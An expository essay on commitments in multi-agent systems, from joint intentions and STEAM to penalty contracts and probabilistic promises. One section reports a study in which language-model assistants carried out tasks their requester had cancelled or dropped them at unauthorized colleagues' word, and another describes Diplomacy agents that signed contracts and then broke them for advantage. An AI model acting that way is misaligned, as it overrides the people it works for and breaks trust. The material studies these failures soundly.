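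In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue that agents accept the overhead of joint activity partly because it protects them against failures and misunderstandings. A team has a *joint persistent goal* to achieve p if its members mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they all want it to become true. They must also continue to believe that each member has p as a *weak goal*, until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately discovered that one of these conditions holds and is trying to make that mutually known.

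A can therefore stop leading as soon as he discovers his mistake. He doesn't need B's permission, but he must let B know. B can keep following through an odd turn because he expects A to tell him if something has gone wrong, and he must not abandon the convoy just because he suspects that A has. Levesque and colleagues think this duty to inform also explains why contracts usually require something concrete. A person who has done what he promised must also be able to show the other party that he has.

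Being told doesn't make the mason any more likely to deliver, but it reduces the carpenter's loss when he doesn't. Take the earlier payoffs of R = 10 for a successful joint plan and s = 6 for the safe option. Suppose that a carpenter who hears of a change promptly can save work worth v = 3 on average. Relying on the mason is then worthwhile if

p × R + (1 − p) × v ≥ s, that is, if p ≥ (s − v)/(R − v).

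With these illustrative figures, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43. At a revision rate of 0.10, the longest workable lead time rises from 4 steps to 8, even though the mason changes his mind as often as before.

Agents can't reach mutual belief if messages may get lost or arrive after an uncertain delay, because a sender never knows whether the last message got through. Levesque and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023), Friedenberg and Halpern showed by example that agents can act jointly without ordinary common belief (another name for mutual belief). They argue that a variant tied to the agents' actions, "action-stamped" common belief, is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behavior.

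### Separating the promise from the rules for leaving it

Cohen and Levesque's definitions combine a pledge with the rules for giving it up. Jennings's 1993 survey, *Commitments and conventions*, separates the two, defining a *commitment* as a pledge to do something and a *convention* as a policy for when an agent should reconsider the pledge and what it should do then. This lets a designer change the rules for withdrawing without changing what it means to be committed. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent cannot stay committed to a goal it knows to be hopeless, whereas Jennings can describe such an agent as committed but following a poor convention.

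One of Jennings's sample conventions is meant for agents that can send only a limited number of messages. Under it, an agent may drop a commitment on Cohen and Levesque's three grounds. If it has achieved its goal, it tells everyone whose work is related. If it has given up, it must tell the partners whose work can't succeed without it. If there is capacity to spare, it also tells partners whose work would have gone better with its help. On the building site, a mason who abandons the window must tell the carpenter at once, but he can wait to tell a plasterer who had hoped to borrow his scaffolding.

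Agents with a joint commitment must meet a stricter minimum requirement. Each must tell all the others if its commitment to the shared goal changes, or if it still wants the goal but no longer wants to pursue it with this team. When a member's commitment changes, the others must check whether the joint commitment is still viable. Jennings says only this requirement distinguishes a team from individuals whose plans depend heavily on each other.

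If the carpenter and the mason share only the goal of building a wall with a window in it, the mason can change the window's width from 90 centimetres to 110 without dropping the goal, so he doesn't have to tell the carpenter. Jennings's model of *joint responsibility* addresses this by having agents commit to an agreed plan as well. They must re-examine the plan if it won't produce the desired result, if they can't carry it out, or if someone has carried it out badly. They then drop the plan but keep the goal, and look for a new plan with the same team. If that fails, they try a different team, and they give up the goal only if they can't find any new plan.

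Jennings also proposes that every method of coordination can be reduced to commitments and conventions. In partial global planning, for instance, the threshold for announcing a change of plan is a convention. But he allows a convention to be empty, so it is hard to think of a method that would count against the proposal. The proposal is more useful as a vocabulary. It suggests that a carpenter who asks for the width of an opening should also ask to be told if the width changes.

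### STEAM

Tambe turned these ideas into working software after watching a simpler approach fail. He and his colleagues had built simulated helicopter pilots for military training, with a hand-written coordination plan for each situation they expected, but others kept coming up in exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of his company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

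In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe replaced the hand-written plans with STEAM, a set of general rules about teamwork that every agent carries. STEAM is built mainly on joint persistent goals, but it also uses ideas from Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans. A group has a full SharedPlan when its members agree on a complete recipe for what they are doing and each step has someone with a plan for it. The other members need only believe that such a plan exists. Most real teams have only a partial SharedPlan, with some steps or roles still undecided.

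In Grosz and Kraus's theory, members also intend *that* their partners succeed. The mason intends that the carpenter's frame will fit, so he has a reason to warn the carpenter of anything that would stop it fitting. An agent that follows this theory works out what to say from what its partners need, whereas an agent with a joint persistent goal follows a fixed rule to announce that the goal has ended. Tambe chose the fixed rule because it takes less reasoning, and added a check for any information the others need for their next step.

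STEAM's agents agree on each joint activity before starting it. The leader broadcasts a request, every member confirms, and the leader repeats the request if someone doesn't answer in time. An agent can end the activity only by updating the team's shared beliefs. A pilot agent that spots enemy tanks on the way home must therefore announce that the flight plan is cancelled and give the tanks' position and direction, so that the whole company can avoid them.

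The agents also know how the team depends on each role. If the activity needs both a scout and the helicopters waiting behind it, losing the scout makes the activity impossible. The team then looks for a substitute, skipping any member whose current role is already critical. If there is no substitute, the team goes home instead of waiting forever.

### Do duties to notify take too many messages?

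An agent that announces every start and finish may spend more time communicating than working, and in a hostile environment its messages may reveal the team. Tambe responds that the theory requires mutual belief, which agents can sometimes reach without a message. For example, if everyone can see that the helicopters have passed a landmark, nobody needs to announce it.

A STEAM agent decides whether to send a message by comparing the risk of silence with the burden of speaking. Let τ be the probability that its teammates don't already know, M the loss if they fall out of step, and C the cost of the message. The agent sends the message if

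τ × M > C.

Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 1. In clear weather, the chance that a teammate has missed a landmark might be 0.05 and the resulting loss 5. The expected loss is then 0.25, so the pilot keeps quiet. If fog raises the chance to 0.5, the expected loss is 2.5 and the pilot reports the landmark. If a teammate has a 0.05 chance of missing an enemy tank and the resulting loss is 100, the expected loss is 5, so the pilot reports the tank even in clear weather. These numbers are illustrative, and STEAM itself used only rough values such as low, medium and high.

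Tambe compared a balanced team that followed this rule with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that sent very few messages. In one test, four pilots flew an attack mission under six conditions that varied in visibility, the penalty for sending messages and the importance of attacking at the same moment. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed. In the normal condition, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a necessary message.

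The cautious team sent so many messages that, with all the agents running on one workstation, Tambe couldn't run it in real time with more than six agents on the attack mission, or more than seven on a second mission in which helicopters carried troops. The objection therefore holds against agents that announce everything, but the balanced team met the duty with far fewer messages.

Cutting messages further is risky, because a team can seem to need very little communication until something unexpected happens. On the transport mission, the reckless team did the job with only one or two messages, fewer than the balanced team used. But when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late at the meeting point, only the balanced team adapted.

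Outside these comparisons, STEAM's pilot agents took part in about ten large military simulations. Expert human pilots set the missions and judged the results favourably, and almost all of the earlier failures disappeared. The transport team reused all 283 of STEAM's rules from the attack team and needed no new ones for coordination. A simulated football team could use only 110 of them, partly because its players had trouble recognizing when a teammate had failed.

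The rule depends on the accuracy of the agents' estimates. If a pilot wrongly assumes that a teammate has seen the tank, its silence does the same harm as deliberately withholding the news. STEAM assumed that pilots in the same place see the same things, and its designers supplied the costs. Tambe did not show that STEAM's balance was the best available. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that the theory of joint intentions comes with no claim of optimality.

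### Who can release an agent from its promise?

The grounds considered so far depend on the state of the world or on the agent's reasons. But the carpenter may also release the mason from making the opening, perhaps because he has sold the frame to someone else. The opening is still possible and the client still wants it, but the mason no longer owes it to the carpenter.

Munindar Singh's work on *social commitments*, from the 1990s onwards, makes room for this. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write such a commitment as four items:

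⟨debtor, creditor, condition, action⟩.

The debtor owes the creditor the action once the condition holds. For example, the mason owes the carpenter a 90-centimetre opening once the lintel has arrived. The creditor can release the debtor, and so can anyone authorized by the creditor or by the rules they both work under. Rank alone doesn't confer this power, so the carpenter's boss can't release the mason without such authorization.

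This form describes a relation between two parties, whereas a joint persistent goal describes their mental states. An outsider can therefore check it from a record of who promised what and who released whom, without knowing what either party believes.

Philosophers disagree about how far partners can bind each other without an explicit promise. Margaret Gilbert holds that two people who do something together, even just taking a walk, are jointly committed to it, and that neither can rescind the commitment alone. If one walker turns back without the other's agreement, the other has been wronged and is entitled to object. On Gilbert's view, the shared intention can survive even after both walkers have privately lost interest, because neither has released the other.

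Bratman's account is weaker because it does not itself require one partner to get the other's consent before leaving. Partners share an intention when each intends that they do the thing together, their intentions support one another, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Partners often do have obligations, but these come from the promises and assurances they give each other.

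Suppose the mason accepts a better-paid job and tells the carpenter. For Gilbert, the mason remains committed until the carpenter agrees to release him. For Bratman, the shared intention ends when the mason's own intention ends, although he may still owe the carpenter something for encouraging him to cut the frame. Under Cohen and Levesque's rules, the mason gave proper notice but had no permitted reason to leave, unless q covered better offers. Under Singh's form, he remains committed unless the carpenter releases him, though a system can also let debtors withdraw and pay a penalty.

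Bratman's view fits people who help each other while saying openly that either may stop at any time. They seem to be acting together, yet neither has grounds to complain if the other leaves. Gilbert could reply that they agreed in advance on how to end the commitment, but then the right to object depends on what they said, much as Bratman thinks. Gilbert's view fits the carpenter better once he has cut his timber, but it could also let a stubborn partner hold the mason to a plan that no longer serves any purpose.

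### Testing the release rule on AI models

Wei, Shen and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether AI models respect the creditor's power to release them from a commitment. In their experiment, a language model acts as an assistant in a company's chat channel. A team member asks it to do something later, such as ordering 12 monitor arms once a quote comes in, and it promises to. Someone then cancels the request, and after some unrelated messages the quote arrives.

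The message might come from the person who made the request, a colleague appointed to decide, another colleague, a manager or a bot. It might be a direct cancellation, a hint, a second-hand report or a claim that the task is impossible. In some episodes, the creditor cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead. Six models each went through 1,080 test episodes, half of which included a written policy on who may cancel.

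An assistant can fail by carrying out a promise after the creditor has cancelled it, or by dropping a promise at the request of someone who has no right to cancel it. Wei and colleagues measured both errors because an assistant can trivially avoid the first by always dropping promises and the second by never dropping them.

Without the policy, the smaller open models tended to ignore valid cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69 per cent of runs where the creditor had directly cancelled it. It would acknowledge the cancellation politely, then do the task a few turns later when the condition came true. Llama-3.1-8B instead dropped promises in 64 per cent of runs even when nobody had cancelled them, so it seems mostly to have forgotten them.

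The larger Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol never carried out a task that the creditor had directly cancelled, but they also dropped promises in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when an ordinary colleague told them to. These figures somewhat overstate how readily the models obeyed, because they also dropped 31 and 17 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled. All of gpt-6.1-sol's 17 per cent came from one badly designed task, which asked the assistant to post an announcement without giving it the text.

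The models resisted even less often when a colleague told them to go ahead after all. Five of the six followed this instruction in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, although the creditor had cancelled. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8 per cent.

#### What a policy and a ledger repaired

Under the written policy, only the requester or someone the requester names may cancel, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. The policy largely fixed the larger models' main error, which was dropping a promise when a colleague directly cancelled it. With the policy, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol dropped promises after such cancellations no more often than when nobody had cancelled. It did little for the smaller models, because knowing who may cancel is little help to a model that has lost track of the cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B carried out directly cancelled tasks in 75 per cent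 of runs with the policy, slightly more than without it.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models a note listing each open promise and its creditor. This reduced unauthorized release in most models, but in three of the four models that had often carried out cancelled tasks, it made that error more common. The note still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it, and the model carried out the task. Adding the promise's current status to the note cut the error by more than half in most of them.

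In the last experiment, the assistant kept a *ledger* of each promise, the person it was owed to, and any change of status. The ledger reduced how often two models without the policy carried out promises after a valid release. The rate fell from 67 to 6 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53 to 4 per cent for Gemma-4-12B. Llama-3.1-8B usually recorded the release correctly but often failed to act on it.

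The ledger on its own also created a new problem, because a model that didn't know who could cancel a promise often recorded anyone's cancellation as valid and then acted on the record. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of unauthorized release, excluding promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 9 to 67 per cent. The models did best with both the policy and the ledger. The table shows how often they handled an episode correctly, which included telling the creditor when someone the creditor had named cancelled the task. Wei and colleagues didn't give the ledger to gpt-6.1-sol, because it never carried out released promises even without the ledger.

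| Model | Neither (%) | Policy only (%) | Ledger only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 29 | 49 | 43 | 83 |

The gain from adding the ledger to the policy is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only for gpt-6-luna. Even with both the policy and the ledger, two of the five models got fewer than half of the episodes right.

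The conversations were scripted and in English, and only the creditor ever answered the assistant's questions. In a real office, a colleague who had wrongly cancelled a task might argue, or might know something the creditor didn't. Most runs had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Wei and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B without the policy, the models carried out fewer cancelled promises but dropped more promises when people with no right to cancel them said to. The smaller and larger Qwen models differed in a similar way, but they also ran on different software and at different numerical precision, so size may not explain all of the difference.

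## Making withdrawal slow or costly

Rules about when an agent may withdraw help only if the agent follows them. The mason may know that a better-paid job isn't a permitted reason to leave, and still leave. The carpenter is safer if the mason can't change course at once, or if he loses something by doing so. Economists and computer scientists have studied both, and in some games delay alone leads agents to the plan that is best for all of them.

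### How delay helps

In most models of repeated games, all players choose simultaneously in every round. Suppose two hunters share their catch, and each gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. As in Skyrms's stag hunt, they can get stuck on hare, because a hunter who tries for stag alone gets nothing, and his partner has no particular reason to expect him to try again.

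Now suppose the hunters take turns to choose, and each must keep to his choice until his next turn. If one switches to stag, both go hungry for a round. But the other then knows that his partner must hunt stag in the next round, so his best choice is to join him. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1997) analyses games of this kind, in which the players cannot all move at once.

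Let δ be the weight a hunter gives to the next round relative to this one. Continuing to hunt hare is worth 3 a round. Switching to stag yields 0 for one round and 4 in every round after that, which averages 4δ a round after discounting. The hunter should switch if 4δ > 3, or δ > 0.75. At δ = 0.9, switching is worth 3.6 a round.

This calculation assumes that the hunters stay with stag once they get there. Lagunoff and Matsui show that one hunter couldn't credibly threaten to go back to hare unless the other did something for him, because their payoffs are identical and he would hurt himself as much as his partner. He would carry out the threat only if he feared something even worse for not doing so, and someone would need to fear something worse still to carry out that second threat. Payoffs can't keep falling forever, so eventually there is no worse outcome to back up the next threat, and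 none of the earlier threats are credible either.

The result holds for any finite number of players, whether turns come in a fixed order or at random. It requires the players to be patient and their payoffs to be the same apart from scale. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hare eats regardless of what his partner does, so the payoffs differ when one hunts hare and the other hunts stag.

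That difference can make many outcomes possible again. Yoon (2001) proved in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* that if no two players have equivalent payoffs and everyone gets a turn within some bounded number of rounds, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the others could hold him down to. In Skyrms's game a hunter can always secure 3, so two patient hunters could settle into a pattern that gives them barely more than 3 each, even though 4 is available.

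Less patient players may do better. Lagunoff and Matsui considered games in which one outcome is best for everyone but the payoffs otherwise differ. They found that if the second-best payoff is low enough, the best outcome is the only one possible at some intermediate levels of patience. A second-best payoff less than 40 per cent of the way from the worst to the best is low enough. In Skyrms's game, hare is 75 per cent of the way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best outcome there. Very impatient hunters never stop hunting hare, because they won't give up a meal today for a better one tomorrow.

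### Revising plans before a deadline

Partners on a building site usually have a deadline for finalizing the plan. *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies two players who prepare their actions before such a deadline. Each player can see what the other has prepared and gets chances to revise at random moments. At the deadline, both carry out whatever they prepared last, and only those final actions affect their payoffs. Some stock exchanges work much like this in the half hour before they open, when traders can publicly post, change and withdraw orders until trading starts.

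If one outcome is strictly best for both players, and they have enough time before the deadline, they almost certainly reach that outcome. The payoffs don't have to be identical, so the result covers Skyrms's stag hunt. The result depends on the deadline, because a player close to it has no time left for elaborate punishments. A hunter who sees his partner prepared for stag will prepare for stag too, and both will then stay with it.

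Suppose both hunters have prepared for hare and each gets on average one chance a day to revise. A hunter who switches to stag risks the hunt beginning before his partner can follow. With Skyrms's payoffs, the switch is worth making if about a day or more remains. If the hunters start five days before the hunt, the probability that they end up hunting stag together is about 98 per cent. Any revision spoiled the hunt in the earlier stag hunt calculation, but here the chance to revise lets the hunters improve on a bad start, because they revise only when it is worthwhile.

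A prepared action differs from an announcement because it may be final. If the hunter's partner sees him sharpening a spear for stag, the partner knows that the hunter may not get another chance to change his plan. The preparation helps them coordinate only if the partner can see it and the two seldom revise their plans at the same moment. If they nearly always revise together, each must again guess what the other will do, and they can remain stuck hunting hare.

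Larger groups can also get stuck at a worse outcome. If one of two hunters switches to stag, only one more has to follow, but in a group of three, two more have to, and one of them may prefer to exploit those who have already switched. Calcagno and colleagues show that the best outcome is still assured if the players' preferences are similar enough, and give a three-player example in which it isn't assured.

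When partners want different things, the one who can revise his choice less often has an advantage. Suppose the mason prefers a 90-centimetre opening and the carpenter prefers one of 110. Each gets 2 if they agree on his favourite, 1 if they agree on the other's, and nothing if the frame doesn't fit. If the mason gets fewer chances to revise than the carpenter, and they start early enough before the deadline, they almost certainly settle on 90. The carpenter knows that the mason may not be able to change again in time, so he gives way. If both can revise equally often, the one who suffers less from a mismatch tends to get the width he prefers. Each agent therefore has a selfish reason to be slow to revise, or at least to seem slow, but if both act on it, they may run out of chances to agree.

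### Switching costs that rise with time

*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) models agents who can change their announced actions as often as they like before a deadline, but each change costs more than it would have cost earlier. A mason is in a similar position when he decides how wide to make an opening in a wall. He can change the width for almost nothing before he lays a brick, but he has to take down a day's work once the wall is half built, and he would hardly consider a change after the lintel is in. In the model, the payoffs and switching costs, rather than a preset order, determine which agent gets to commit first.

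In their main example, an established firm (the incumbent) faces a rival that might enter its market. The table lists the incumbent's payoff first.

| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The market opens on day 20, and on day t a change of plan costs t. Before day 10, a rival that is being fought will pull out, because doing so costs less than the 10 it would otherwise lose. The incumbent knows this, so before day 5 it will start a fight against a rival that has entered, because the change costs less than the 5 it gains by driving the rival out. The rival can't wait for this threat to lapse, because entering after day 3 costs more than the 3 it would earn. It therefore stays out from the start, and the incumbent never has to fight.

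Neither firm changes its plan, although both could do so hundreds of times. Caruana and Einav prove that when two players have two actions each, they make at most one switch between them. The order and exact timing of moves don't matter as long as both players can revise often enough. With three or more players, the order can matter.

An agent may announce a plan it doesn't intend to carry out, even when changing plans becomes more costly over time. In another of their examples, a player has one action that is always better for it. If it chose that action at once, the other player's response would leave it with a payoff of 1. It therefore announces the worse action and waits until changing would cost 7, when the other player can no longer profit from switching. It then switches to the better action and ends up with 13 − 7 = 6. The other player isn't deceived, since both can work out the whole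 sequence in advance, but anyone who assumed the first announcement was the final plan would be wrong.

### Paying to leave

Partners can also agree on what a withdrawal will cost. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) note in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that automated negotiation systems had traditionally treated contracts as binding, so agents couldn't respond to later events. A contract could instead list the events that would end it, but this is often impractical. The mason and the carpenter would have to think of every event that might matter and agree on whether each had happened.

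Under a *leveled commitment contract*, either side may leave for any reason by paying the other a penalty fixed in the contract. Neither side has to prove anything about the outside world. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, which can range from none to binding in practice.

Suppose the contract is worth 10 to the mason. While it is in force, he receives one outside offer, equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 30, and he can do only one of the two jobs. If he leaves, the carpenter loses 12. If leaving carries a penalty F, the mason leaves when the offer minus F exceeds 10, so the probability that he leaves is (20 − F)/30 for penalties up to 20.

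The table compares the results with those of a binding contract. The last three columns show the average gain or loss, counting the penalty as a payment from the mason to the carpenter.

| Penalty | Mason leaves for offers above | Probability of leaving | Mason | Carpenter | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 67% | +6.67 | −8.00 | −1.33 |
| 8 | 18 | 40% | +2.40 | −1.60 | +0.80 |
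| 12 | 22 | 27% | +1.07 | 0 | +1.07 |
| 16 | 26 | 13% | +0.27 | +0.53 | +0.80 |
| 20 or more | never leaves | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mason and carpenter's combined payoff is highest with a penalty of 12, which is exactly what the carpenter loses if the mason leaves. An offer of 20 would give the mason 10 more than the contract, but the carpenter would lose 12, so the mason should stay. An offer of 25 would give him 15 more, enough to cover the carpenter's loss with 3 left over. A penalty of 12 makes the mason take the carpenter's loss into account, so he leaves only when he gains more than the carpenter loses. Lawyers and economists call breaking a contract in that case *efficient breach*.

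If the carpenter alone could set the penalty, he would choose 16. He would then profit whenever the mason left, but the mason would turn down offers between 22 and 26 that could have made both better off.

#### Deals that a binding contract rules out

Sandholm and Lesser proved in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* that such penalties can make a contract worthwhile for both sides when no binding contract would be. In the same example, the mason would take the outside offer, which averages 15, if he had no contract. Suppose the finished window is worth 4.5 more to the carpenter than he already pays. The mason would want at least 5 more to sign a binding contract worth 10, and the carpenter would lose by paying that.

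With a penalty of 12, the contract is worth 11.07 to the mason, because he can still leave for a very good offer. He now needs only 3.93 more to sign. If the carpenter pays him a signing fee of 4.2, which the mason keeps whatever happens, both are better off. The mason is less reliable than he would be under a binding contract, but that option was not available.

#### Waiting for the other side to leave

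So far only the mason has had outside offers. Sandholm and Lesser (2002) point out in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* that if the carpenter has them too, each has a reason to hold back from withdrawing. If one withdraws first, the one that waited collects the penalty instead of paying it and is free to take its own offer.

Suppose the contract is worth 16 to each agent and the penalty for leaving is 6. Each agent privately receives an offer between 0 and 30, and both decide at the same time whether to leave. If both leave, the penalties cancel out. An agent that ignored its partner's choice would leave for any offer above 22, which happens 27 per cent of the time. But an agent with an offer of 23 does better by staying, because its partner might leave and pay it the penalty. When both agents reason this way, each leaves only for offers above about 23.6, or 21 per cent of the time.

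Some beneficial withdrawals therefore never happen. The loss is small in this example, since each agent still averages about 17.6, compared with 16 under a binding contract and 15 with no contract. Sandholm and Lesser likewise found that leveled commitment raised all parties' expected payoffs despite this kind of waiting.

Protocols for leaving a contract can differ, for example in who must announce first. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that the protocols they compared all produced the same expected total welfare when the price and penalties were optimal for each. The parties could also divide the gains as they liked without reducing the total. This equivalence fails when agents care about risk as well as average payoffs, as a small workshop facing a penalty of 12 very likely would.

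### Does full compensation encourage too much reliance?

If the carpenter will be compensated for everything he loses when the mason leaves, he has no reason to worry about whether the mason will stay. Scholars of contract law object that full compensation therefore encourages people to rely too heavily on promises that may not be kept.

In the example, suppose the carpenter can spend 3.5 on special fittings that make the finished window worth 4 more to him but are useless if the mason leaves. If the mason must compensate him in full, the carpenter gains 0.5 whatever happens, so he buys them. The fittings raise his loss from a withdrawal, and so the compensation, from 12 to 16. The average value to the mason of being free to leave falls from 1.07 to 0.27, so the mason loses 0.80 while the carpenter gains 0.50.

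The objection is right about compensation that grows with the partner's spending, but a penalty fixed in advance avoids the problem. If the mason owes a fixed 12 for leaving, he stays with probability 0.73. The carpenter then doesn't buy the fittings, because they would cost him 3.5 and bring him only 2.93 on average. Leveled commitment contracts set the penalty at the start and so have this advantage, but the parties must estimate the carpenter's loss before the work begins. If they estimate it at 8 when it is really 12, the mason will leave too often. The carpenter also has a reason to exaggerate his loss.

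### Team members who weigh outside offers

A team member who withdraws is more likely to lose standing, and with it the better assignments, than to pay colleagues a penalty. Around 2000, researchers at Harvard and Bar-Ilan University studied this kind of loss with a simulation called SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments). *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) reported the initial experiments.

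*Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, by Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus, simulates agents that commit to team tasks and then receive conflicting outside offers. An agent that accepts an offer defaults on its task, which hurts the team, particularly if nobody else can take over. The team gives more valuable work to agents with fewer past defaults, so an agent must weigh the immediate gain from an offer against the better work it could lose later. The paper treats this as a problem any rational team member faces.

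Like a penalty, a loss of standing raises the offer an agent needs before it will leave. But it doesn't compensate the partner, who has to bear the loss caused by the withdrawal. That is hard on the partner, though it gives the partner a reason not to rely too heavily on the agent.

The penalty also shrinks as the project nears its end. Suppose a default gives the mason assignments that reduce his payoff by 1.2 a week. Ten weeks before the end, this amounts to a penalty of 12, and he leaves for 27 per cent of outside offers. Two weeks before the end, the penalty is only 2.4, and he leaves for 59 per cent. A carpenter who depends on the mason's reputation should be most careful about work due in the final weeks.

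Glass and Grosz also gave the agents *social consciousness*, so that an agent cared about being a responsible team member, apart from any effect on its income. Such an agent may accept a worse result for itself in a particular case because everyone, itself included, does better in the long run when agents behave that way. In some conditions, an intermediate level of social consciousness gave better team results than an extreme one. The penalty table suggests a possible reason, which is that an agent that never defaults also turns down offers worth far more than the harm to its team.

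Grosz, Kraus and Sullivan (2002) compared two sets of social norms and found that agents responded similarly to changes in their environment under both. All these agents followed decision formulas the researchers had written, so the experiments can show how a given rule performs, but not whether an agent free to pursue its own advantage would adopt it.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents that did look for their own advantage. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. Players often need each other's support to gain ground, but they reveal their moves simultaneously and the rules don't make them keep an agreement.

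The researchers let their agents sign contracts in which two players each accepted limits on their next moves. For example, one might promise not to march into a province if the other moved its army elsewhere. To choose a contract, an agent simulated how the game would probably go with and without it, and looked for terms that benefited both sides. Agents that could make these contracts, and always kept them, outperformed agents that couldn't negotiate.

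The honest negotiators were also easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues built one kind of agent that signed contracts and then moved as if it hadn't. Another kind assumed its partner would keep the contract and planned its moves accordingly, so it could attack where the partner had promised not to defend. Both did significantly better than the honest negotiators, and the second kind did overwhelmingly better. In terms of the earlier example, these agents faced no penalty for leaving, and their victims' predictability made leaving more profitable.

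The researchers then tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract with them. Others went further and tried to reduce the offender's chances for the rest of the game, even when this also hurt their own. Both responses made breaking contracts less beneficial, but active punishment worked much better than refusing to negotiate.

Finally, the researchers let a contract-breaking agent learn, over many games against the punishing agents, when a breach was worth it. It ended up keeping more than 99.7 per cent of its contracts. It broke the rest mostly late in the game, when the immediate gain was large and the victim had little chance to retaliate, and this still gave it a slight advantage. Because a party loses less by defaulting near the end of a project, one would expect the same pattern.

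These agents exchanged formal proposals and were not language models, so the study can't show whether a language model would break a promise for gain. The punishment also depended on agents that the researchers had built to punish. An agent free to choose may prefer to leave a breach unpunished, because retaliating takes effort it could spend on winning. Kramár and colleagues warned that cooperation could gradually erode in this way, and suggested that agents might need reputations that follow them from one game to the next.

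## Promising a probability of delivery

Penalties and punishment can stop a mason from abandoning a job, but they can't ensure that his supplier delivers the lintel on time. If he promises to finish the opening by Friday and the lintel comes late, he breaks his promise even though he did everything he should have. He could promise only what he can guarantee, but then he may never promise anything.

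He could attach conditions, such as dry weather and a lintel by Wednesday, but the carpenter may not know how likely they are to be met. A penalty for leaving has the same drawback because the partner can't tell from it how likely the agent is to pay it and go, as Durfee and Singh (2015) point out in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*.

The mason can instead promise that the opening will be ready by Friday with a probability of at least 0.8. This is a *probabilistic commitment*, a promise that a stated condition will hold by time T with probability at least q. The carpenter can use q directly in the reliance condition, so with the earlier payoffs he should cut the frame if q is at least 0.6.

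An agent can often promise earlier delivery only with a lower probability. In an example from Durfee and Singh, a program can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5, because its faster tool works in fewer cases. The human operator gets ready to use the result if she receives the first promise, but starts on the analysis herself as a backup if she receives the second.

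### From forecast to obligation

Ping Xuan and Victor Lesser brought uncertainty into agents' commitments in 1999. They gave three reasons why an agent might not deliver: its actions may not have the intended effect, its goals may change, or its beliefs about the situation may change, including its belief that the partner still relies on it. In their approach, an agent tells its partner how likely each outcome is, so the partner can prepare even for the unlikely ones.

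In 2007, Stefan Witwicki and Edmund Durfee made the promise a constraint on planning. The agent that makes the promise is the *provider*, and the agent that receives it is the *recipient*. The provider considers only plans that deliver by the promised time with at least the promised probability, and chooses the one that is best for itself.

Durfee and Singh argue that earlier work mostly treated the probability as a prediction about whatever plan the agent was following. A mason who says "0.8" on Monday as a prediction can take another job on Tuesday and revise the figure to 0.1. If the 0.8 is also an obligation, he has to act in a way that makes it true.

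### Keeping a promise when the outcome fails

Let π be the provider's *policy*, its rule for what to do in each situation, and let s₀ be the situation when it makes the promise. The policy must satisfy

Pr(the condition holds at T, given s₀ and π) ≥ q.

An agent controls its actions but not everything that follows from them, so Durfee and Singh judge it by its policy. Suppose the mason orders a lintel from a supplier who is on time 80 per cent of the time, and stands ready to build. He has kept his promise of an 80 per cent probability even if the lintel comes late. If he forgets to order one, he has broken the promise, even if he happens to find an old lintel in his yard and has the opening ready. Durfee and Singh say an agent is "acting in good faith" when it follows a policy that meets the condition.

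The provider may still change its plan. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, 2016), which has the same title as the earlier paper, lets the provider switch to any policy that is consistent with its actions so far and would have met the promise if followed from the start. The new policy doesn't have to offer probability q from the present moment on, because bad luck may have made that impossible. For example, if the lintel still hasn't come on Thursday evening, no plan gives the mason a 0.8 chance of finishing by Friday.

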